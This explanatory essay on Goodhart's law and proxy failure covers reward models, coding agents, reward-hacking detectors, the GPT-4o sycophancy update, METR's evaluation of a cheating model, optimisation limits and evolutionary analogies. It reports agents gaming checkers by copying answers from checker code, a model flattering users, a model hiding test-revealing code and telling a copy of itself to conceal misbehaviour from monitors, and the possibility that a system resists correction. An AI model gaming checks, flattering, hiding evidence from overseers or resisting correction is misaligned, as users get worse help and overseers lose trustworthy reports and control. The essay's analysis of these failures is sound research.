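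The size of the answer-only judges' advantage is uncertain. They learned by a different method from the thinking judges, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, and may share their biases. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, much larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. When an answer-only judge with 4 billion parameters trained a writer of the same size, 94% of the writer's stories at its peak rating began with the same line, a repetition that human readers would probably have penalised more than the gold judge did.

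### Rewards from automatic checkers

For programming tasks, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the result, for example by running tests. Flattery cannot raise the score this program gives, but the program checks only what its author thought to test. When an AI system gets a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

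Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, studied a public collection called Terminal-Wrench, which records AI agents working on command-line tasks. In 3,632 of the runs, an agent passed the check by exploiting it. In another 2,352, an agent completed the task honestly. Belenky and colleagues apply Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms to coding agents, partly with examples of their own and partly with exploits from the collection:

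| Form | What the user asks for or checks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Fast code | Writes fast code that nobody can maintain |
| Extremal | As many lines as possible covered by tests | Writes trivial tests that run every line and check nothing |
| Causal | Unit tests, as a sign of correct code | Adds tests that pass, without the careful work that usually goes with testing |
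| Adversarial | Output that matches the expected answer | Reads the checker's source code and copies the answer |

The regressional example fits badly because the proxy fails by leaving out maintainability, not through noise. A checker that wrongly passes 5% of broken programs at random would be a better example. An agent that submits 50 broken programs to it has a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

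Extremal failures are also hard to distinguish from adversarial ones. In 2,243 of the runs, the agent produced a program that satisfied the checker without doing the work. Belenky and colleagues call this extremal, because the agent takes passing the check to an absurd extreme. But the prompts had told these agents to look for exploits, so the failures could just as well be adversarial. Because of that instruction, the collection also cannot show how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to, or whether they cheat more as training continues.

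The scores in these runs are inflated because the checker passes programs that do not work. It is less clear that performance on the actual goal fell, since a user who receives such a program is roughly where they started, unless they trust the checker's result and rely on the program.

Belenky and colleagues also trained a small model to detect exploits. It caught 83% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs. But when they searched for inputs that would fool it, they found that changing one token in a short artificial sequence raised its estimated probability of hacking from 0.3% to 88%. If a developer penalised agents for high scores on this detector, it would become another proxy that the agents could exploit.

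### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a failure of this kind in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company believes this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was a reasonable proxy, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened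 the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them tracked flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, as one would expect with a model that flatters its users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results instead of the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

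The thumbs-up signal and the trial with users both measured what people liked at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, gives the goal as helping people explore ideas and make decisions. It may only become clear much later whether ChatGPT has done that. A 2025 post of the same title on the company's community forum quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Quarterly returns create the same conflict between short and long horizons in business.

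The GPT-4o update is better evidence than the coding exploits that optimising a proxy can make the goal itself decline, because OpenAI, which wanted users to like the model, concluded that the model had become worse. But OpenAI published no measurement of the harm and no comparison of successive versions that would show when the model began to get worse. It had also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

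### One model, three time horizons

Reward hacking can also spoil tests of what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

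METR (2026) reports three estimates, which depend on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A small example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose that in ten attempts at long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators exclude the attempts with cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks could be well beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it, depending on how cheating is counted.

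None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for something other than the skill the task was meant to test. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors, based on the general trend and other test results that OpenAI shared.

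In this case, cheating inflated the model's score without making the model any less capable, but it made it harder for METR to find out what the model could do. The results do not show that training on automatic checkers taught the model to cheat. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since a company that notices and reports cheating would probably also notice something worse. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) But METR would worry more if later models seemed to behave much better. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A developer that keeps adjusting its models until the monitors detect nothing may end up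 with models that behave well or models that hide their misbehaviour better. METR says a test before release cannot distinguish these outcomes, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

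## Methods for limiting proxy failure

Stopping at the turning point would prevent overoptimisation, but a regulator who sees only the proxy can't tell where that point is. Any stopping rule therefore has to rely on something else the regulator knows, such as roughly how far the proxy can differ from the goal.

### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derived a rule of this kind for agents in small simulated worlds. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Using these frequencies as coordinates makes each way of behaving a point, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. The proxy and the goal weight them differently, so the two rise fastest in different directions, with some angle between them.

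If that angle is below 90° and the agent starts inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the goal too. Once the agent hits a face, it can only slide along that face. With each new face, its path turns further from the proxy's direction, so the same change in behaviour gains less proxy reward, and the path may eventually start to lead away from the goal, even without any noise or gaming.

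To apply the rule, the regulator needs an upper limit *θ* on the angle between proxy and goal. The agent should stop when its gain in the proxy per unit of distance falls below sin *θ*, on a scale where moving straight in the proxy's direction gains 1.

Suppose *θ* is 30°, so the threshold is 0.5. On a face at 40° to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises by cos 40° = 0.77 per unit of distance, so the agent continues. In the worst case, the goal's direction is 70° from the path, and the goal still rises by 0.34 per unit. On the next face, at 70°, the proxy rises by only 0.34 per unit, so the agent stops. If it continued, the goal's direction might be 100° from the path, and the goal would fall by 0.17 per unit. But the goal's direction could also be on the other side of the proxy's, only 40° from the path, and then stopping would forgo a gain of 0.77 per unit.

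Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on thousands of randomly generated worlds and pairs of rewards. Performance on the goal fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule guards against the worst goal that the angle allows, and about four experiments in five had no drop to prevent. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

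The regulator also needs an accurate value for *θ*. It can estimate this from expert judgements of a sample of behaviour, but if the true angle is larger than the limit, the agent may do as much harm as it would with no rule.

Neth considers the simpler policy of stopping as soon as the goal starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. OpenAI in effect followed this policy when it withdrew the GPT-4o update a few days after release. But Neth points out that the harm may appear late, and that a fall in the goal may have some other cause. If pupils learn less in the year after a school introduces bonuses, the cause may be the bonuses or an epidemic that closed the school for a month. Institutions may also have legal reasons to keep optimising, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

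Developers can also limit how far ahead a system optimises. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training that never updates a model on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so the model has no incentive to develop plans that pay off later. Rewarding only early results can harm later ones, as when companies pursue quarterly returns, so the method adds a separate signal of approval for the model's actions. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), cited in the paper, found that this combination can avoid multi-step reward hacking. Its success presumably depends on how well whoever gives the approval can foresee the consequences of those actions.

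### Penalties for moving away from ordinary behaviour

The KL penalty on language models is a softer limit. Developers subtract from the reward *β* times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. This combined score is highest when the original probability of every answer is multiplied by exp(reward/*β*) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If one answer scores 3 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises about 20-fold when *β* is 1 and about 400-fold when *β* is 0.5. An answer that has zero probability under the original model still has zero probability after this change.

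The penalty for diverging from the original model targets extremal Goodhart, since the reward model is least likely to score answers accurately when they are far from the original model's. The evidence for the penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping early, and Raychev and colleagues found that their story-writing models improved as they loosened the constraint. Keeping the divergence small also gives little protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

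Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, and assume that proxy and goal have a positive correlation *r* across the situations and actions it produces. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy so that the goal ends up lower than under the base policy. Their threshold is the break-even point, so a system can be well past its turning point without counting as a reward hacker.

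They prove that

goal gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²))

The proxy and goal gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, *χ*², is the average of (new probability / old probability) over what the optimised system does, minus 1. With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a *χ*² of 1, the goal must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a *χ*² of 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the goal may have fallen.

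The condition for a guaranteed improvement closely resembles the early-stopping rule. If *θ* is the angle whose cosine is the correlation *r*, then √(1 − *r*²) is sin *θ*. In both cases, the proxy gain divided by a distance must exceed sin *θ*. Here the distance is the square root of *χ*².

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a model does things the base policy hardly ever does. If the base policy gives an answer one time in a billion and the model gives it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.15, but the *χ*² divergence is about 100,000.

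Laidlaw and colleagues also have the penalty compare how often the system and the base policy end up in each situation, whereas the usual penalty compares their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A system could give slightly less insulin each time, staying close to the base policy in every choice, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

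They tested the penalties on five tasks. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the optimised cars learned to block on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The table gives median scores on the goal, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on choices | *χ*² penalty on situations and choices | Trained on the goal |
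|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, however, the policy trained with the usual penalty met the goal about as well as the base policy, while the one trained with the new penalty did better. For the chatbot, each answer counts as a single choice, so the two penalties differ only in their formula. Their scores there differ by less than the variation between runs.

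These are the results at whichever penalty strength worked best. A developer who can't measure the goal couldn't pick that strength, although the new penalty also did well over a wider range of strengths. The formula suggests a strength, but using it requires knowing *r*, which means measuring the goal on at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. No penalty of this kind can help much when the base policy is bad. In the pandemic task, the *χ*² penalty closed only about a ninth of the gap between the base policy and training on the goal itself.

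### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which limits optimisation in a way that bounds the expected harm. It ranks the options in a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, by their proxy score, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the AI safety institute where she worked, picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. This is because picking from the top fraction *q* makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

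Suppose that one ordinary plan in 1,000 is a disaster that the proxy fails to detect, and that it costs as much as 100 points of proxy score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worst case for each quantiliser is:

| Plans it picks from | Average proxy score | Chance of disaster, at most | Score minus worst expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
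| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1% | 0.75 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 10% | −7.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 100% | −96.6 |

Each step after the first multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less than one point of proxy score. Picking from the top 10% is the best of these four choices, but only given the assumed severity and frequency of disasters, and a designer would rarely know either. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a version in which the designer sets the threshold by hand, and leaves open how an agent could find the threshold itself.

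*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantiliser to someone taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The method works even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten, provided that the heap as a whole is sound. The heap stands for a trusted distribution, and the paper raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but it provides few examples of tasks that people cannot do themselves.

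The bound also weakens over a series of choices. A system that picks from the top 10% ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor showed quantilisers doing badly in repeated games.

Best-of-*n* sampling from a language model has almost the same property, since it can make no answer more than *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample. This bound is a real restraint with 10 samples, but it excludes very little with 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues used.

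*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better an option can be than its proxy score suggests. Without that limit, ordinary options that are far better than their scores suggest could offset far worse ones in the average, and the quantiliser might pick only the bad ones. Only copying the base distribution is then safe. If instead there is a limit on how much worse an option can be than its score suggests, either copying or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

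Carey then trained quantilisers on people's recorded attempts at three computer tasks. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy was how far it leaned. An agent that optimised this proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat the full optimiser in all three tasks. Compared with an agent that simply imitated people, the strictest quantiliser did much better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of these was video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. A likely reason is that the quantilisers had too few examples to learn from. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so a quantiliser that learns from the top 1% has about four games to imitate.

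*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that methods that limit optimisation provide too little safety for the performance they sacrifice, because they restrict a system's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is fine. Carey's results suggest that the size of this sacrifice depends on the alternative. A quantiliser may perform worse than an optimiser with a good proxy, but it did better than an optimiser with a bad one.

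### Combining several proxies

A developer can try to make a proxy harder to exploit instead of optimising it less, for example by training several reward models and combining their scores. Neth cites Coste and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) as an example of this technique from machine learning.

Averaging reduces regressional Goodhart if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*. The average of *k* models then has an error variance of

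*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*

Averaging five models reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share many errors.

Taking the lowest score instead of the average protects better against exploits. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an odd one at 0.5, 1 and 5. The odd answer has the higher average (2.17 against 2.0) but the lower minimum (0.5 against 1.9). However, a good but unusual answer also loses if just one model wrongly gives it a low score.

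Neither method helps when all the models overrate the same answer, for instance because the people who made the comparisons liked flattery. Similarly, Neth points out that a whole set of proxies can omit features that nobody can measure as easily as a single proxy can.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. At each stage, the designer works out how much the goal would gain from putting slightly more resources into each feature. The next proxy covers the two features with the largest and smallest gains, while the other features stay fixed. Under the compactness condition, repeating this leads to the best feasible state.

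In the website example, suppose revenue is 7, engagement and diversity are 5 each and well-being is 1, for a total of 18. The squares of these values add up to the limit of 100, so the site has no attention to spare. Cutting revenue by 0.1 frees enough attention to raise well-being by more than 0.5. If the site optimises revenue plus well-being and keeps engagement and diversity unchanged, revenue and well-being both end at 5, and the total reaches its maximum of 20.

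Neth objects that this requires measurements people don't have, which is why they needed a proxy. To know that well-being should be in the next proxy, the website's designers would have to know how low it was and how much a small increase would be worth. They would also need to keep diversity fixed, which is hard without measuring it. Any feature might turn out to matter most, so they would need to be able to measure all of them.

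Neth accepts the broader idea that changing proxies can sometimes prevent failure. An occasional expensive measurement may be enough to show when a change is needed. A school system can't interview every pupil every week, but it could interview a few hundred a year and change the test when scores and interviews diverge. Gao and colleagues' untested calculation about training a new reward model partway through depends on the same idea. But people who game the old measure will start learning to game the new one as soon as it is in place.

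### Selecting cages instead of hens

A breeder who wants more eggs can breed from the hens that lay most, but a hen may lay more than her cage mates partly because she bullies them. Suppose a gene for aggression adds 20 eggs a year to the hen that carries it and takes 10 from each of her cage mates. In any cage, carriers lay 30 more eggs than the others, so a breeder who compares individuals will choose carriers. Once all nine hens in a cage carry the gene, each gains 20 eggs but loses 80, so she lays 60 fewer than if none of them carried it. A breeder who compares the total eggs from each cage would reject that cage.

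Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried this with a line of White Leghorns. (He later helped to make the Trojan gene prediction.) He housed the daughters of each father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. He reports these changes:

| Annual figures | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
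| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by about four percentage points per generation. Better survival accounts for more than half of the extra eggs, because hens that lived 348 days would have produced about 181 eggs even at the old rate of laying.

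Muir compared the selected line with unselected hens caged alone, of which 9.1% died in a year. By generation 6, the selected hens survived as well in groups as unselected hens did alone, and Muir suggests that they no longer needed their beaks trimmed. This comparison shows that group selection worked, but not how much worse individual selection would have done, because the control line wasn't selected.

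Selecting hens by the output of their whole cage takes into account the harm they do to each other. It doesn't count harm to other cages, so a cage that somehow raised its output at the expense of the next one would still be selected. Housing sisters together also helps, because an aggressive hen's cage mates probably share her genes, so aggression lowers the whole cage's output instead of producing one successful hen among several victims. Most human teams aren't families, so a team bonus leaves each member with a reason to slack.

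Selecting among groups instead of individuals does not fix a measure that a whole group can inflate. Kentucky, for example, rewarded whole schools, and its test scores were still inflated.

### Competition between firms and populations

Competition can select between groups, as a breeder does. If one firm rewards its staff for a useless number and its rival doesn't, the rival should eventually take the first firm's customers. Similarly, in the soil model, newcomers could move into patches that cheaters had ruined.

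Competition can take a long time to remove a bad metric. Suppose one reduces a firm's growth from 3% a year to 1%. A rival that starts at the same size and keeps growing at 3% will need about 35 years to become twice as large, and by then the firm's managers may have set and gamed well over a hundred quarterly targets. Natural selection has the same problem when individuals reproduce and die much faster than populations do. A trait can then take over a population long before any neighbouring population can replace that population.

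Competition may also be absent, as it was for Hanoi's colonial government and is for a single well-mixed population. Where customers or students themselves judge by the proxy, competition keeps a bad proxy in use, as Princeton found with grade inflation. Even effective competition selects firms for staying in business, so it protects the public only to the extent that harming the public also hurts the firm.

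### The argument for a principled limit on general-purpose AI

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, even without evidence that a particular system has passed its turning point. They reason that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, model size and computing time are finite, and that the objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want. The effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the resulting error, which nobody can measure without being able to write the goal down. Because the error can grow in the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, they consider strong Goodhart a "plausible default". They conclude that developers need a limit because they can't locate the turning point in advance, and a capable system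 past that point might resist correction.

The weak step in the argument is assuming harm by default when the error's tail is unknown. Errors aren't necessarily heavy-tailed just because developers can't show that they're light-tailed. Maier and colleagues also write that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which makes the safe cases look rarer than they are. In the exam example, when a normal error has twice the spread of the goal, the goal still rises by a fifth of a point for each extra point of score. In the example where the goal lay between 0 and 1, a normal error had a heavier tail than the goal, yet the average goal kept rising as selection tightened.

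Measurements of reward models don't settle the question either. Several open models have roughly light-tailed rewards on familiar kinds of text, which counts against the most pessimistic theorems. But a light-tailed error can still do harm if it depends on the goal. The measurements also cover the answers a model might give, whereas Maier and colleagues apply the theorems to the models that training might produce.

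Experiments differ on how common the harm is. Karwowski and colleagues saw the goal decline in fewer than one in five experiments, but they used randomly generated rewards in tiny worlds. Unrestrained optimisation left the goal below its starting level in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks, but they chose tasks whose proxies were likely to fail, including three that earlier researchers had used as examples of reward hacking. The language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues and their successors are closer to the systems in question, and in them the goal usually declined under enough optimisation. These experiments and the theorem on omitted features, which requires no assumption about tails, support Maier and colleagues better than the tail theorems do.

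The argument may not need harm to be the default. Suppose further optimisation would gain 5 units if the proxy still tracked the goal and lose 100 if it failed. Optimising further would be a bad bet once the chance of failure exceeded 5/105, or about 5%. But the argument then depends on how large and permanent the loss would be, and therefore on the claim that a system past its turning point would resist correction. Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who dispute that such resistance is inevitable.

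It is also unclear where to set the limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough without some idea of where the turning point is. The evidence on capacity is thin, and Raychev and colleagues found that model size affects the turning point, whereas Gao and colleagues had found no effect.

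Developers could instead watch for the turning point during training by having people judge a sample of the model's work at regular intervals. This would catch the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues measured. It is less reliable against adversarial failures, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. *Embedded Agency* describes these failures as the hardest to observe at low levels of optimisation.

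## Whether these failures share one mechanism, and how far evolution is an example

Muir made hens live longer by selecting whole cages instead of single birds. This result supports paying whole teams instead of single workers only if aggressive hens and selfish workers do harm for the same reason. The same condition applies to any remedy borrowed from another field, so it matters whether proxy failure has one cause or several.

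### The case for a single mechanism

John and colleagues argue that these failures share one mechanism, and they list two dozen examples, from monetary policy to plant embryos. They claim that whenever a sufficiently complex system pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal.

They argue that because no regulator can foresee every circumstance, even random change would tend to weaken the link between proxy and goal. Optimisation weakens it more, because it steers the system towards circumstances where the link breaks. In Hanoi, tails became a bad guide to the number of rats because the bounty itself had made rat farming worthwhile.

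They also try to fit Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms into this account. In regressional and extremal Goodhart, the regulator draws a wrong conclusion from the proxy, but nothing in the world has to change. In causal and adversarial Goodhart, someone's actions change how the proxy relates to the goal. John and colleagues reply that a wrong conclusion also has effects once someone acts on it, as when a robot takes an action it has wrongly rated as best.

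The idea that optimisation pushes a proxy away from its goal fits noise poorly. A university that admits the top 1% on a noisy exam will be disappointed by some of its students, but the exam will predict ability just as well next year. The exam's errors were there from the start, and strict selection exposed them. The remedies also differ, since lowering an estimate to allow for luck does nothing to stop people from breeding rats to collect a bounty on them.

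The four forms share a general pattern, but not a mechanism. In each, optimisation finds options that score high on the proxy, including any that score high for reasons unrelated to the goal. Whether the goal then declines, how soon, and what would help depend on those reasons.

John and colleagues acknowledge that existing models of proxy failure are specific to their own fields, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. They also worried that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing". The journal published their article with twenty commentaries by 35 authors, and several of the commentaries led them to refine their claim.

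One refinement separates closed from open proxy failure. In closed failure, the original subject of the research, optimising the proxy makes it a worse guide to the goal. In open failure, the proxy is poor for some outside reason, as when fishing fleets removed the fish from the waters where young penguins look for them. Relying more heavily on the proxy may still help in an open failure, but it will tend to make a closed one worse.

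However, the same facts can fit either description, depending on what one takes the goal to be. Psychologists often measure a trait with a test that nobody has properly shown to measure it. If their goal is to understand the trait, this is an open failure, because the trait is hard to observe. If their goal is to publish valid results, it is a closed failure, because competition for space in journals favours simple scores over awkward questions about what the scores mean.

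### Disputes about the goal

A social psychologist argued that the Hanoi bounty had a bad goal rather than a bad proxy. The colonial government was trying to recreate France in Vietnam, and its French sewers gave rats an ideal home in a tropical city. On this view, no method of counting dead rats could have rescued the project, and residents gamed the bounty because the whole arrangement was imposed on them. In an experiment the psychologist cited, people cheated when they saw the experimenter's instructions as arbitrary, but the cheating disappeared when the instructions were clear and procedurally fair.

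John and colleagues agree that some goals, including this one, should be abandoned, but they think the commentator goes too far in blaming goals instead of proxies. Nobody will ever fully achieve justice or safety, but an imperfect measure of either can still be useful to people who want more of it.

Hanoi's sewers explain why the city had so many rats, and colonial rule may explain why residents felt no duty to help get rid of them, but neither explains why the number of tails stopped tracking the number of rats. That happened because a tail earned the same money whether the rat came from a sewer, a farm or another province. The cheating experiment does suggest that residents who thought the government fair might have farmed fewer rats, so perceived fairness belongs among the things that limit proxy failure.

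Attributing goals to animals is harder, because there are no officials to ask what the goal is. John and colleagues rely on teleonomy, the practice of describing a system as if it had a goal because the description is useful. Jonathan Bartlett objected in his commentary that without some rule for identifying goals, an investigator can invent a purpose to suit each case. He recommended a test by Mossio and Bich, under which a process has a goal if it uses energy and helps to maintain the system that carries it out. A bird's keeping itself warm clearly passes, but it is less clear that a population's persistence does, since its members may do nothing to maintain the population as a whole.

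John and colleagues do not address this test in their reply. They deny that any system has a single correct goal, and say that a claim of proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agents the observer has in mind. Another commentator, Pernu, had proposed always using the goal of the larger system, so that addiction would be judged by the person's welfare and not by the dopamine system's success. John and colleagues answer with the example of companies that make money from addictive products. The market is the larger system in that case, but most people would still judge the outcome by what happens to the customers.

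Nonacs, a third commentator, argued that a peahen who picks a showy male isn't making a mistake. Her sons will inherit the tail and other peahens will want them, so her choice serves her fitness even if the tail indicates nothing else. The authors accept this, but ask the reader to imagine a second island where predators catch every peacock with a long tail. All else being equal, the birds there would waste less on display and have higher average fitness. This is a good reply because it replaces an argument about what peahens are for with a measurable difference between two populations.

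### Two comparisons with evolution

Nonacs and the authors could both be right because they were making different comparisons. In the *lineage comparison*, fitness, meaning reproduction relative to rivals, is the proxy and the lineage's survival is the goal. In the *drives comparison*, fitness is the goal, and the proxies are the drives and cues that guide an animal's behaviour. The two are easy to confuse because fitness has a different role in each.

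| | Lineage comparison | Drives comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Reproduction relative to rivals | Hunger, attraction, a liking for sweetness |
| Goal that an observer assigns | Survival of the population | The organism's fitness |
| What raises the proxy | Natural selection, over generations | The organism's behaviour, within its life |
| How it fails | A trait benefits its carriers and harms everyone | A cue no longer goes with the benefit it once indicated |
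| Examples | The Trojan gene, cheating in *Myxococcus*, the fast-eating grazers | Beetles on bottles, penguins following plankton, spiders accepting empty parcels, addiction |

Male club-winged manakins have evolved wings that win mates, and the ornithologist Richard Prum argues that these wings have made the species as a whole less able to survive. That is a failure in the lineage comparison but may not be one in the drives comparison, because a female who prefers such wings may be choosing well for her own descendants.

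People also have goals of their own, which complicates the comparison with drives. Sweetness evolved as a guide to sugar, and the sweetener aspartame activates the same taste receptor about 200 times as strongly. Someone who drinks diet cola to lose weight defeats the biological function of sweetness but gets what they want. In his commentary, George Ainslie makes a similar point about birth control, which can improve people's lives while reducing the number of their offspring. These cases are failures only if judged by what benefits the genes rather than by the person's own goals.

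Each comparison has a counterpart in machine learning. The lineage comparison corresponds to training that optimises the wrong quantity, as when a reward model's score rises while the answers get worse. The drives comparison corresponds to a system that was trained on the right reward but acquired a tendency that served that reward only under training conditions. A better reward model would help with the first problem but might do nothing about the second.

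### Survival as a goal that no one has

Natural selection has no purpose, so in the lineage comparison survival is a goal only because an observer treats it as one. Biologists used to be less careful about this. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding so that their population won't exhaust its food. George Williams disputed this kind of explanation in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), arguing that a benefit to the group does not make a trait a group adaptation, and that biologists should not explain a trait by selection among groups when selection among individuals is enough. For example, a herd of deer may benefit from being able to outrun its predators, but its members are fast because fast deer outlived slow ones.

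Reece, Pollitt and colleagues (2011), in *The Meaning of Death*, complain that the older view survives in remarks about cooperation helping a species to persist, decades after biologists rejected it. They discuss malaria parasites, which are single cells that sometimes seem to kill themselves. Many researchers have supposed that the parasites do this to keep the infection from killing the animal that carries it. Whether selection could favour such a suicide depends on Hamilton's rule:

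*r* × *b* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is what the dying parasite loses in reproduction, *b* is what the others gain, and *r* is how closely related they are. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. If all the parasites belong to one clone, *r* is 1, so *rb* − *c* is 2 and suicide can evolve. If *r* is a quarter, *rb* − *c* is −0.25 and it can't.

In a single clone, then, selection does favour what is best for the group. The group's survival is more than a goal that an observer assigns, because traits can evolve by promoting it. This is a problem for the lineage comparison, because the groups whose survival can best be described as a goal are those in which selection is least likely to sacrifice it. A mixed population of cooperators and cheaters may have no trait that evolved to keep the population going, so it can die out without any trait having failed to do what it evolved to do.

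Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, stressed the same gap between what benefits genes and what benefits the species in his 2007 essay "Evolving to Extinction". One of his examples is the ratio of males to females. Suppose every mother has four young. If three are daughters, the number of mothers triples each generation, and if two are, it only doubles. A few males can father all the young, so a group with mostly daughters grows faster.

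Selection still removes the surplus of daughters. If there are three females to every male and each female has four young, each male fathers twelve on average. A mother with three daughters and a son therefore has 24 grandchildren, while a mother with two of each has 32. A tendency to have more sons spreads until the sexes are about equal, and the group's growth slows from tripling to doubling each generation.

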